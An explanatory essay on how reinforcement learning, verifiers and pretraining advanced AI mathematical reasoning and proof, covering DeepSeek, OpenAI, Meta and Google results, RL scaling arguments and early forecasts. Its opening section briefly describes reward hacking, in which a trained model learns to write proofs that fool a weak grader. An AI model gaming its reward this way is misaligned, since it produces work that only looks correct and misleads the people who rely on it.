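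Proofs written in ordinary language need a grader that can read them. The reward models used in preference tuning can do this in principle, but they output a score without working through the argument. Aggarwal and colleagues describe them as prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to write responses that score well without being good. A language model that reasons before giving its verdict should be less prone to this.

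DeepSeek took this approach in late 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. It trained one model to find the errors in a written proof and score the proof 0, ½ or 1, then used those scores to train another model to write proofs. The grading model could give a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there, so DeepSeek also checked whether the reported errors were real.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a grader on problems with known answers, then had it compare several solutions to the same problem and used its judgments as rewards. This produced better results in mathematics and physics than a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker. Training the grader on solutions from the model it would be grading helped. A grader trained this way outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model used without special training.

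Better graders also make more problems usable for training. The same researchers used a strong model to check answers while training four small models on 248,000 problems whose answers were equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. The small models gained between 7 and 18 points on a test of such problems, and between 7.5 and 17.5 points on the 2024 AIME, where the answers are plain numbers.

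Model graders are the only one of the three kinds of verifier that can misjudge an argument, and reinforcement learning will search for arguments they misjudge. A weak grader would reward text like the convincing proofs of false statements in *BrokenMath*.

### From DeepSeekMath to Muse Spark

The first public results were modest. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model using about 144,000 questions, with at most 1,024 tokens per solution. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The rewards came from a trained reward model, so this was a forerunner of RLVR more than an example of it.

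In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It also published two charts in which the AIME score rose steadily as o1 used more computation for reinforcement learning or for answering. It did not publish the training method.

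DeepSeek published a method in January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1. The more informative experiment was a variant called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages, so DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on a small collection of readable solutions before reinforcement learning.

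According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the processors used for training), or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. R1-Zero is good evidence for the general-pipeline view, at least for problems with final answers, because a general-purpose base model went from poor to very good at competition problems without a proof assistant, human solutions or much additional computation.

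Companies then scaled up this stage quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning computation as its predecessor, o1, and there was a similar increase between two generations of xAI's Grok.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) is one of the more detailed recent accounts from a large company. Meta rewarded the model for correct answers and subtracted a penalty for thinking time. On the training problems, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, both for single attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems kept out of training. Meta describes pretraining as the stage where the model acquires its core abilities and reinforcement learning as a way to amplify them.

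### Why longer thinking pays

The simplest way for a model to use more test-time compute is to write a longer chain of thought. Another way is to make many attempts and take the most common answer, which works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistaken ones usually reach different answers. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%. Several copies of a model can also work in parallel, as in Muse Spark, so the user doesn't have to wait for one copy to think longer.

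Writing a longer answer helps only if the model uses the extra text well. A base model that writes more may just repeat itself or add new errors to old ones. RLVR trains the model to use the extra text well, without needing a reward for length.

With 20-step solutions, as before, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 36% of the problems. Suppose that in some attempts it also checks each step, and so corrects half of its errors. Each step is then right 97.5% of the time, and the model solves 60% of the problems. If half of a large group of attempts include checking, they will have an average advantage of about +0.24, and the others about −0.24. Training therefore makes checking more common, which makes the solutions longer. It can reinforce trying a second method or abandoning a hopeless one in the same way.

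R1-Zero's solutions grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, though DeepSeek did not try to control their length. The philosopher Toby Ord noted this in the online discussion of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). The essay argues that most of the first reasoning models' improvement came from this extra length. In its example, reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at a fixed length, but contributed much more by letting it make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

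Some of the improvement that people attribute to reinforcement learning comes from test-time compute, although the model couldn't have used the extra tokens well without the training.

Longer reasoning isn't always better, and developers pay for every token. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty on thinking time, and the model first improved by thinking longer. On some tests, including the AIME, it then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, before lengthening its solutions again and improving further.

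### Returns from more reinforcement learning

For pretraining, scaling laws let a company estimate what a larger run will achieve. Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, *C* is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and *R*₀ is the starting success rate. *A* is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited computation. *C*_mid is the computation needed to get halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

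If a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1, the model will reach 40% at *C*_mid, about 56% with ten times as much computation, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. The second tenfold increase adds only about 3 points.

The main test of the formula was a 100,000-GPU-hour run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of the run and used it to predict the second half, which closely followed the prediction. They call their training recipe ScaleRL.

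Many of the technical choices they tried changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer did raise the ceiling, from 52% to 61%, although this made little difference once they had combined it with their other improvements. Allowing solutions of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, which is more evidence that this stage builds on the scale of the earlier ones.

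All these predictions covered less than a threefold increase in computation and used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested other kinds of problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation.

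Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning. A company can therefore forecast the next doubling in mathematics fairly well, but it may not be able to tell from the early part of a run where performance will level off. Meta's straight-line results have the same limitation.

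### Ord's objection

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works but argues that it uses computation very inefficiently. His main evidence is a pair of charts from the o1 announcement. A hundredfold increase in computation for answering raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

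He then compares this with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Other researchers' estimates suggest that matching one of these steps takes about 1,000 times as much computation at answering time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, matching a step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation.

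Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to total training computation. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

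His explanation was that reinforcement learning gives the model very little information. In an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimated that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training run. A pass or fail result provides at most 1 bit per attempt, and an attempt may take 10,000 tokens or more. The result provides the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. He acknowledged that these are upper limits on what a model can learn and that bits differ in value, since whether a solution works matters more than the exact wording of a forum comment.

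One commenter on *How well does RL scale?* found a gap in this explanation. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation for the same result, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right but keep its slope. Ord's evidence concerns the slope, which would become shallower only if the inefficiency got worse during training.

Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit and suggested that solutions getting longer during training could explain part of the difference. If each solution is longer than the last by a constant amount, the total computation grows as the square of the number of training steps. A hundred times as much computation then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. Developers could reduce this effect by controlling the length of solutions, as Meta does by penalizing thinking time.

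Another commenter objected to treating the two kinds of computation as interchangeable. An older model's score stops rising at some level however long it thinks, and reinforcement learning can raise that level. Ord replied that users still have to pay for the longer thinking to get the benefit.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer chains of thought account for much of the gain, but disputes how reliable the numbers are. OpenAI removed the values from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as a standard GRPO recipe, though the comparison used much less computation than OpenAI does.

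Epoch AI also says that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three.

Ord makes a good case that scaling up reinforcement learning took little additional computation for o1 and o3, but would take much more once it used as much as pretraining. His argument is a much weaker reason to expect mathematical progress to slow down. Less than a year after he wrote his essay, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI hasn't published how much of that came from reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether the method became more efficient or the company just spent more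 on it and on everything else.

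## What did the first experiments with large models find, from 2020 to 2022?

Eight papers, most of them by researchers at OpenAI and Google, are the main basis for the claim that early experiments made AI-assisted proof likely. Four are about formal proof and four about problems with a final answer. In the first, from 2020, a model attempted theorems and learned from the results, four years before OpenAI announced o1.

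### GPT-f and the Metamath library

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI trained to prove theorems in the proof system Metamath. Every step in a Metamath proof takes a theorem from the library and replaces its variables with expressions that fit the case at hand. The library contained about 38,000 proofs, with about 3 million steps in total. The researchers set aside about 1,000 proofs for a final test and another 1,000 for comparing models during development.

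GPT-f worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. Suppose the statement is 3 + 2 = 5, and the library defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. One useful theorem is:

If *A* = *B* and *C* = *B*, then *A* = *C*.

For the conclusion to match the goal, *A* has to be 3 + 2 and *C* has to be 5, but *B* could be anything. Metamath's own proof uses 4 + 1 for *B*. This replaces the goal with two new ones, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1. The second is the definition of 5, so only the first needs a proof.

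Conventional theorem provers have trouble finding a good *B*, because there are infinitely many possible expressions and the right one doesn't appear in the goal. A language model can write one, which was the main reason researchers tried using language models.

A single guess is often wrong, so a search program called the model many times:

1. From its list of unproved goals, the program picked the one it had reached through the steps that the model considered most probable.
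2. The model wrote 32 candidate steps for that goal.
3. A proof checker threw out the invalid steps, and the program added the new goals from the valid ones to its list.

The search succeeded when a chain of steps left nothing to prove. Otherwise, it stopped after 128 rounds. The researchers normally ran four searches per theorem.

They compared models pretrained on different kinds of text before learning Metamath. The table shows the share of development theorems each model proved.

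| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| General web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web text, then program code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web text, then code, mathematics papers and a mathematics forum | 34.8% | 42.6% |

General web text has little to do with formal proof, but it added 8 points to the larger model's score. The technical text added another 3 points, though there was only about 6% as much of it. Pretraining also made size more useful: the larger model was less than 3 points ahead without pretraining and almost 8 points ahead with both kinds of text. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 700 million. Polu and Sutskever suggested that the Metamath library might be too small for a model of that size to benefit.

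They then had the 700-million-parameter model search for proofs of the training theorems, retrained it on the results, and repeated the process. The model learned from the new proofs and also learned to predict whether a goal was provable, which helped the search choose its next goal. Two rounds raised the score from 42.6% to 47.2%. Training on the new proofs alone raised it only to 43.2%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict which goals were provable. Running 32 searches per theorem instead of 4 then raised the score to 56.5%.

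On the final test, GPT-f proved 56.2% of the theorems, compared with 21.2% for the previous best system. That system had only about 300,000 parameters and used less computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one idea. The development scores give a better sense of the separate effects. Pretraining added 11 points, retraining on the model's own attempts about 5, and extra searching 9.

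GPT-f also found shorter proofs of theorems already in the library, and Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of them. As far as the researchers could tell, this was the first time a deep-learning system had contributed to a formal mathematics library. The new proofs made the library more elegant but established no new theorems.

Polu and Sutskever thank Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, among the colleagues who inspired many of the ideas. Pachocki, who believes that scaling drives progress, was therefore close to a project dedicated to theorem proving.

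### More training data from the same proofs

Specialists write libraries of formal proofs by hand, so there is little data to train on, and a large model soon starts memorising it. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) presented a way to extract more training data from an existing library, Lean's mathlib, which then had about 46,000 lemmas.

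A Lean user writes a proof as a series of short commands, called tactics, which might simplify an expression or apply a certain lemma. Lean turns these commands into a complete low-level proof, which states every detail the user left out. Han and colleagues' method, called PACT, turns these low-level proofs into nine kinds of exercise for the model. These include filling in a missing part of a proof, predicting the next lemma, and guessing a theorem's name from its statement.

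A model with 837 million parameters, trained on these exercises and the tactics that people had written, proved 48.4% of 3,071 held-out theorems. The same model trained on the tactics alone proved 32.2%, and Lean's own automatic search proved 9.9%. With the tactics alone, the model began to overfit after about 1 billion tokens, while with PACT it kept improving for about 71 billion.

All these models had been pretrained on web text and then on technical text like that used for GPT-f. Han and colleagues report a score without the technical text for only one setup, where leaving it out lowered the success rate from 46.0% to 40.4%. PACT therefore added to the benefit of pretraining rather than replacing it.

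The held-out theorems came from random places in the library, as they did for GPT-f, so a proof in the training data could use a test theorem as a lemma. To rule this out, the researchers also tested their best model on 2,807 theorems added to mathlib in the five weeks after they collected the data. It proved 37.1%. Many of the new theorems were routine, and Lean's automatic search proved 21.8% of them, but some involved definitions the model had never seen. Over a third of the proofs the models found were shorter than the human versions, and Lean users added some of them to the library in 19 contributions credited jointly to the model.

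### Learning from the model's own proofs

PACT still depended on a fixed library, which a good enough model would eventually exhaust. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead gave a model statements to prove, without their proofs. In each round of this method, called expert iteration, the model attempted the statements, Lean checked the attempts, and the researchers retrained the model on every proof it had found so far. Expert iteration is simpler than the reinforcement learning that later produced o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but in both, the training signal comes from checking the model's own attempts.

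They first tried it on the theorems in mathlib. After eight rounds, the model proved 62.6% of held-out theorems with one attempt each, up from 56.3%, and it had generated more than 90% of its training data. It improved even though the data had included human proofs of all the training theorems from the start. Using the same amount of computation to search more, without retraining, helped less.

A test with 5,600 artificial inequalities made the difference between retraining and extra attempts clearer. A program generated the inequalities by combining well-known ones, up to six layers deep, and the model received proofs of only 100 easy examples. Without retraining, the model proved none of the 800 deepest inequalities, however many attempts it made, but with retraining it proved six.

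The main target was miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in formal language. For practice, the researchers wrote 327 textbook and competition problems in Lean, again without proofs, and the model eventually solved 100 of them. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 33.6% of the 244 test problems before practice and 36.6% after, a gain of 3 percentage points, or about seven problems. On a second set of 244 problems, the gain was 6 points. The best earlier result on the test problems was 29.2%, but with only eight attempts per problem. The solved problems included two adapted from the IMO, one of them in a much weaker form than the original.

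Writing 327 problems in Lean by hand is slow, and the method needs a steady supply of new ones. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could translate mathematics from English into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on program code, were each given a few example translations in the prompt but no further training. Isabelle's largest library would have made up at most 0.18% of Codex's training data, and the web contained almost no examples of the same mathematics in both English and Isabelle.

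One problem, from the 1987 IMO, is to prove that no function *f* from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. Codex wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and concludes "False", which is the standard way to state this in Isabelle. It also worked out from the words "into itself" that the function's values are non-negative integers. Codex perfectly translated 38 (25%) of 150 randomly chosen competition problems.

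Even translations of this quality were useful for training. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were valid Isabelle. A prover based on a smaller language model proved 782 of these. After training on its proofs, it proved 1,011, and its score on the miniF2F test rose from 29.9% to 35.2%. Judging by the sample of 150, many of the translations were probably wrong, but a model can still learn from a correct proof of a badly translated statement.

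### Generated exercises and word problems

The other four papers did not use proof assistants. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) asked whether the scaling laws for language also held for images, video and mathematics. For mathematics, they trained a series of models only on program-generated exercises in subjects such as arithmetic, algebra, calculus and probability. The smallest model had about 12,000 parameters, and each later model was about eight times as large as the one before.

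The loss followed the same kind of scaling law as for language. On a test of harder problems, the exponent α was 0.17, so ten times as much computation removed about 32% of the reducible loss, compared with about 10% for language, where α was 0.048. The fit also gave an irreducible loss of 0.14, although a perfect model would have a loss of zero because each question determines its answer.

Scale helped less with problems harder than those in training. The generator has a difficulty setting, and Henighan and colleagues trained the models on levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Performance fell steadily as the problems got harder. Larger models did better on the hard problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. A small and a large model with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder levels. These models weren't trained on ordinary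 text and had to answer without writing out any steps, so the result may not apply to models like GPT-3.

The same paper includes a small experiment with models from the GPT-3 family, which had been pretrained on ordinary text. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models gave some probability to small numbers near those in the question. Somewhat larger models favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability.

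Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that multi-step problems were difficult even for OpenAI's largest model. They introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps, and trained GPT-3 models on 7,500 of them with worked solutions. In one problem, the 175-billion-parameter model had to find Jeff's share when he and Brad split $100 and Jeff got four times as much as Brad. It correctly wrote 5*x* = 100, but then got *x* = 25 and answered that Jeff gets all $100. The models could use a calculator for arithmetic but could not go back and correct a wrong step.

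A simple extrapolation suggested that reaching 80% by making the model larger would take 10¹⁶ parameters, so the researchers instead trained a second model, a verifier, to recognise good solutions. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each as right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier learned to predict these marks. On a new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier rated highest.

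With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. But writing 100 solutions with the smaller model takes over three times as much computation as writing one with the larger model, even without counting the verifier's computation. The verifier also made little difference until it was trained on enough problems.

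When Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, without writing out the steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

A few months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a model to write such steps without training it to, by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one of the standard examples, described in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. An ordinary prompt would follow the question with only the answer, while a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the reasoning. Other researchers had already tried a similar idea, called "scratchpads", mainly for programs.

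With these eight examples, the largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better on GSM8K than GPT-3 had with thousands of training problems and a verifier. PaLM was about three times as large as GPT-3, so the improvement wasn't due to the prompt alone. But the experiment is good evidence for the general-pipeline view, because PaLM was a general-purpose model and a short prompt was enough to bring out an ability it had acquired in pretraining. The technique worked only in sufficiently large models.

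### Minerva

The best-known result of the period came from Google in June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by continuing to pretrain three sizes of PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. About half of the text came from web pages with mathematical formulas and half from scientific papers. Much of the work went into keeping the formulas intact when extracting text from the web pages. Minerva answered in ordinary language without a calculator or any other tool.

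The researchers tested the models on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems, with four worked examples in each prompt. They either took one solution per problem or had the model write many and chose the most common answer. The table shows Minerva's results with both methods and PaLM's with single solutions.

| Parameters | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | MATH: Minerva with voting | GSM8K: PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva |
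|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The best published score on MATH had been 6.9%, so 50.3% was a large improvement. But the table only partly supports the idea that general scaling was responsible. On MATH, the smallest Minerva did better than a PaLM more than 60 times its size, so training on technical text mattered more than scale. On GSM8K, whose problems use everyday language and simple arithmetic, the largest PaLM scored far higher than the smallest Minerva, and training on technical text added only 2 points to the largest model's score.

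OpenAI's latest public model at the time, davinci-002, scored 19.1% on MATH under the same conditions, more than twice the largest PaLM's score. A model could therefore improve on PaLM without Minerva's extra training, but the comparison doesn't show how much technical text davinci-002 was trained on.

Lewkowycz and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, whatever the reasoning. They also collected 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses, leaving out any that asked for a proof. Minerva solved 31% of these problems with voting.

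One of the sample solutions in the paper is a proof for a Polish school exam problem, which asks the student to show that (*a*² + *b*²)/2 > ((*a* + *b*)/2)² whenever *a* and *b* are different. Minerva correctly reduced this to (*a* − *b*)² > 0, then justified that inequality by writing that the square of a real number is positive. That is false for zero, and the proof never uses the condition that *a* and *b* are different, which rules out zero here. The gap is easy to fix, but Lean would have rejected the proof.

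### Size, checking and retraining

Pretraining on ordinary text and code helped models with formal proof in three proof systems. Polu and Sutskever thought that much of what carried over might be shallow, such as handling syntax. But their model did better after pretraining on mathematics than on code alone, which suggested to them that some of it was deeper.

Larger models nearly always did better. With PACT, the success rate rose from 35.1% at 121 million parameters to 39.8% at 163 million and 48.4% at 837 million. When Wu and colleagues gave PaLM a school problem about girls lining up in rows, only the largest of the three versions translated it correctly. For proof search, however, Polu and colleagues found that although a larger model was better on any single attempt, many attempts by a smaller one often achieved more with the same amount of computation.

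More attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the good ones. Voting, which selects the most common answer, raised the largest Minerva model's score by half, but it fails when that answer is wrong. A trained verifier can recognise a correct solution even when few attempts reach it, but it also makes mistakes. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, because a larger collection was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. A proof assistant rejects wrong proofs, and GPT-f's score was still rising at 32 searches per theorem.

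Retraining models on checked proof attempts worked in Metamath, Lean and Isabelle. Together with Codex's translations, this suggested a way to make up for the shortage of formal mathematics. One model could translate existing problems into formal statements, and another could train on its attempts to prove them, which a proof assistant would check. The gains on competition problems were only a few points, but each team ran just a few rounds of retraining with models of under a billion parameters.

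These findings support the claim that AI-assisted proof was coming more strongly than the claim that it would come without work aimed specifically at mathematics. GPT-f, PACT and the two retraining projects all involved training specifically for theorem proving, and Google trained Minerva on text selected for its mathematical content. Only the chain-of-thought experiments and Codex's translations used models without special mathematical training.

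### Long arguments, new ideas and open problems

None of these experiments tested a long argument. GSM8K problems take at most eight steps, and Minerva could write no more than 512 tokens, about a page. Polu and colleagues' model found Lean proofs of mathlib theorems that averaged four steps, though one step can include a lot of automatic calculation. The researchers thought their models' main limitation was that they couldn't chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. More searching was not a practical solution, since the number of possible proofs multiplies with every step.

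The experiments also showed little evidence of new ideas. Mathematicians often get through a difficult proof by inventing an intermediate statement, proving it, and using it to prove the rest. The models in the Lean experiments could propose such statements, but these often took only a few steps to prove and didn't necessarily change the structure of the argument much. GPT-f's choice of 4 + 1 in a proof like the one above could be called a very small invention.

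Advanced mathematics was difficult even when the model only had to state a theorem. Wu and colleagues asked Codex to translate "An arbitrary product of compact spaces is compact", a basic theorem of topology. Codex used the wrong kind of product, because the same word can refer to numbers, sets or spaces. Models then could also take in only a few thousand words at once, too few for a theory with many definitions of its own. Wu and colleagues expected that translating whole theories would require new research ideas. In March 2026 a language model began to formalize the point-set topology in a standard textbook, again in Isabelle. It produced 199 definitions and 806 theorems and lemmas in 24 days of work, according to *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026).

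None of these eight papers reported solving an open problem. The library theorems already had proofs, and the competition problems had known solutions. The theorems added to mathlib after PACT's training were new to the model, but people had already formalized them. Finding a proof is also easier for a known theorem than for an open conjecture, because a proof certainly exists and, for a library theorem, the lemmas it needs are usually in the library already.

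## Did people at the time conclude that AI proofs were coming?

Dated predictions are a better test of what the early experiments suggested than hindsight is, because the people who made them didn't know how AI would do in mathematics after 2022. Anyone who does know can easily find signs of it in those experiments. One of the first predictions came from researchers who saw larger models solving most language tasks and thought mathematics was an exception.

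### An extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the MATH benchmark and tested four sizes of GPT-2 on it, after training the models on millions of practice exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. The smallest model, with 0.1 billion parameters, solved 5.4% of the test problems, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, solved 6.9%. They calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if that trend continued. (A computer science PhD student who didn't like mathematics got 40% on a sample of 20 problems.) They concluded that strong mathematical reasoning would need new algorithms.

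The calculation assumes that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters is about 1.2 tenfold increases and added 1.5 points, or roughly 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, for a total of about 10³⁵ parameters.

An extrapolation this long is very sensitive to small errors. The test had 5,000 problems, and if the largest model had solved 25 more, the same method would have given about 10²⁸.

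The line was, however, a reasonable forecast of what size alone would achieve. It gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and the largest PaLM, a model of that size, scored 8.8% in 2022. (The conditions differed, since Google gave PaLM worked examples in the prompt but didn't train it on MATH.) The extrapolation failed because it held everything except size constant. Minerva was the same size as that PaLM but reached 50.3% because it was trained on technical text and used voting.

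Hendrycks and colleagues already had evidence that the training text mattered. After training on the practice exercises, their smallest model did about as well as a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger and hadn't trained on them. They also tested written-out steps, but the largest GPT-2 did worse when it wrote a solution before answering, scoring 5.3%. They suspected that one mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong, and suggested that written steps might help once models became more reliable. They were right, but nothing in their results indicated that this would happen only a year later.

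### The forecasting contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on MATH, commissioned more systematic forecasts of the best MATH score on 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays for accurate predictions, competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

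Steinhardt thought the last figure was remarkably high, and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The site limited how much uncertainty they could express, which made their ranges too narrow. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

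The timing exaggerates the error for 2022, because Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low. The best score was 69.6% in June 2023, and Barnett's (2021) public forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

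Machine learning researchers probably did no better than the forecasters. Steinhardt's evidence was mostly anecdotal. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), an online discussion, reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the team whose model won gold at the Olympiad in July 2025. Wei recalled that in 2021, as Steinhardt's PhD student, he had predicted a MATH score of 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

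Forecasts improved once people had seen Minerva. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) looked for improvements that were already achievable. For example, when the 62-billion-parameter Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, it solved at least 68% of problems with valid reasoning in one or more attempts. Choosing the most common answer gave the right one only 43% of the time, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could raise the score a lot.

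Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the June 2023 result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. In a separate tournament, "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records) at first gave a 5% chance that the 2024 result would exceed 55%, apparently because they had missed Minerva. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

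Steinhardt also checked whether his forecasts had been right for the right reasons. The improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, came from GPT-4 with no extra training, while the improvement on MATH came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. He had expected this difference, so people could forecast mathematics scores well by 2022 without believing general training would be enough.

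### The Olympiad bet

The best-known early prediction about proofs comes from a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. They discussed the International Mathematical Olympiad in November 2021, and Christiano published their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold.

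Christiano posted the bet after OpenAI announced its results on formal competition problems. He treated this as a last chance to adjust the numbers but left his own unchanged. So at least one well-informed person looked at the early experiments and still thought gold by 2025 very unlikely. But he had never worked on theorem proving and called his forecast a test of "a particular intuition". He also thought there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that people had historically invested little in the field.

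Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025, although he too had thought gold unlikely, at 16%. Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit this should earn. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, and Christiano's relative weight would have risen by only about 10%. One commenter thought even this was too much for a question that neither man had studied closely.

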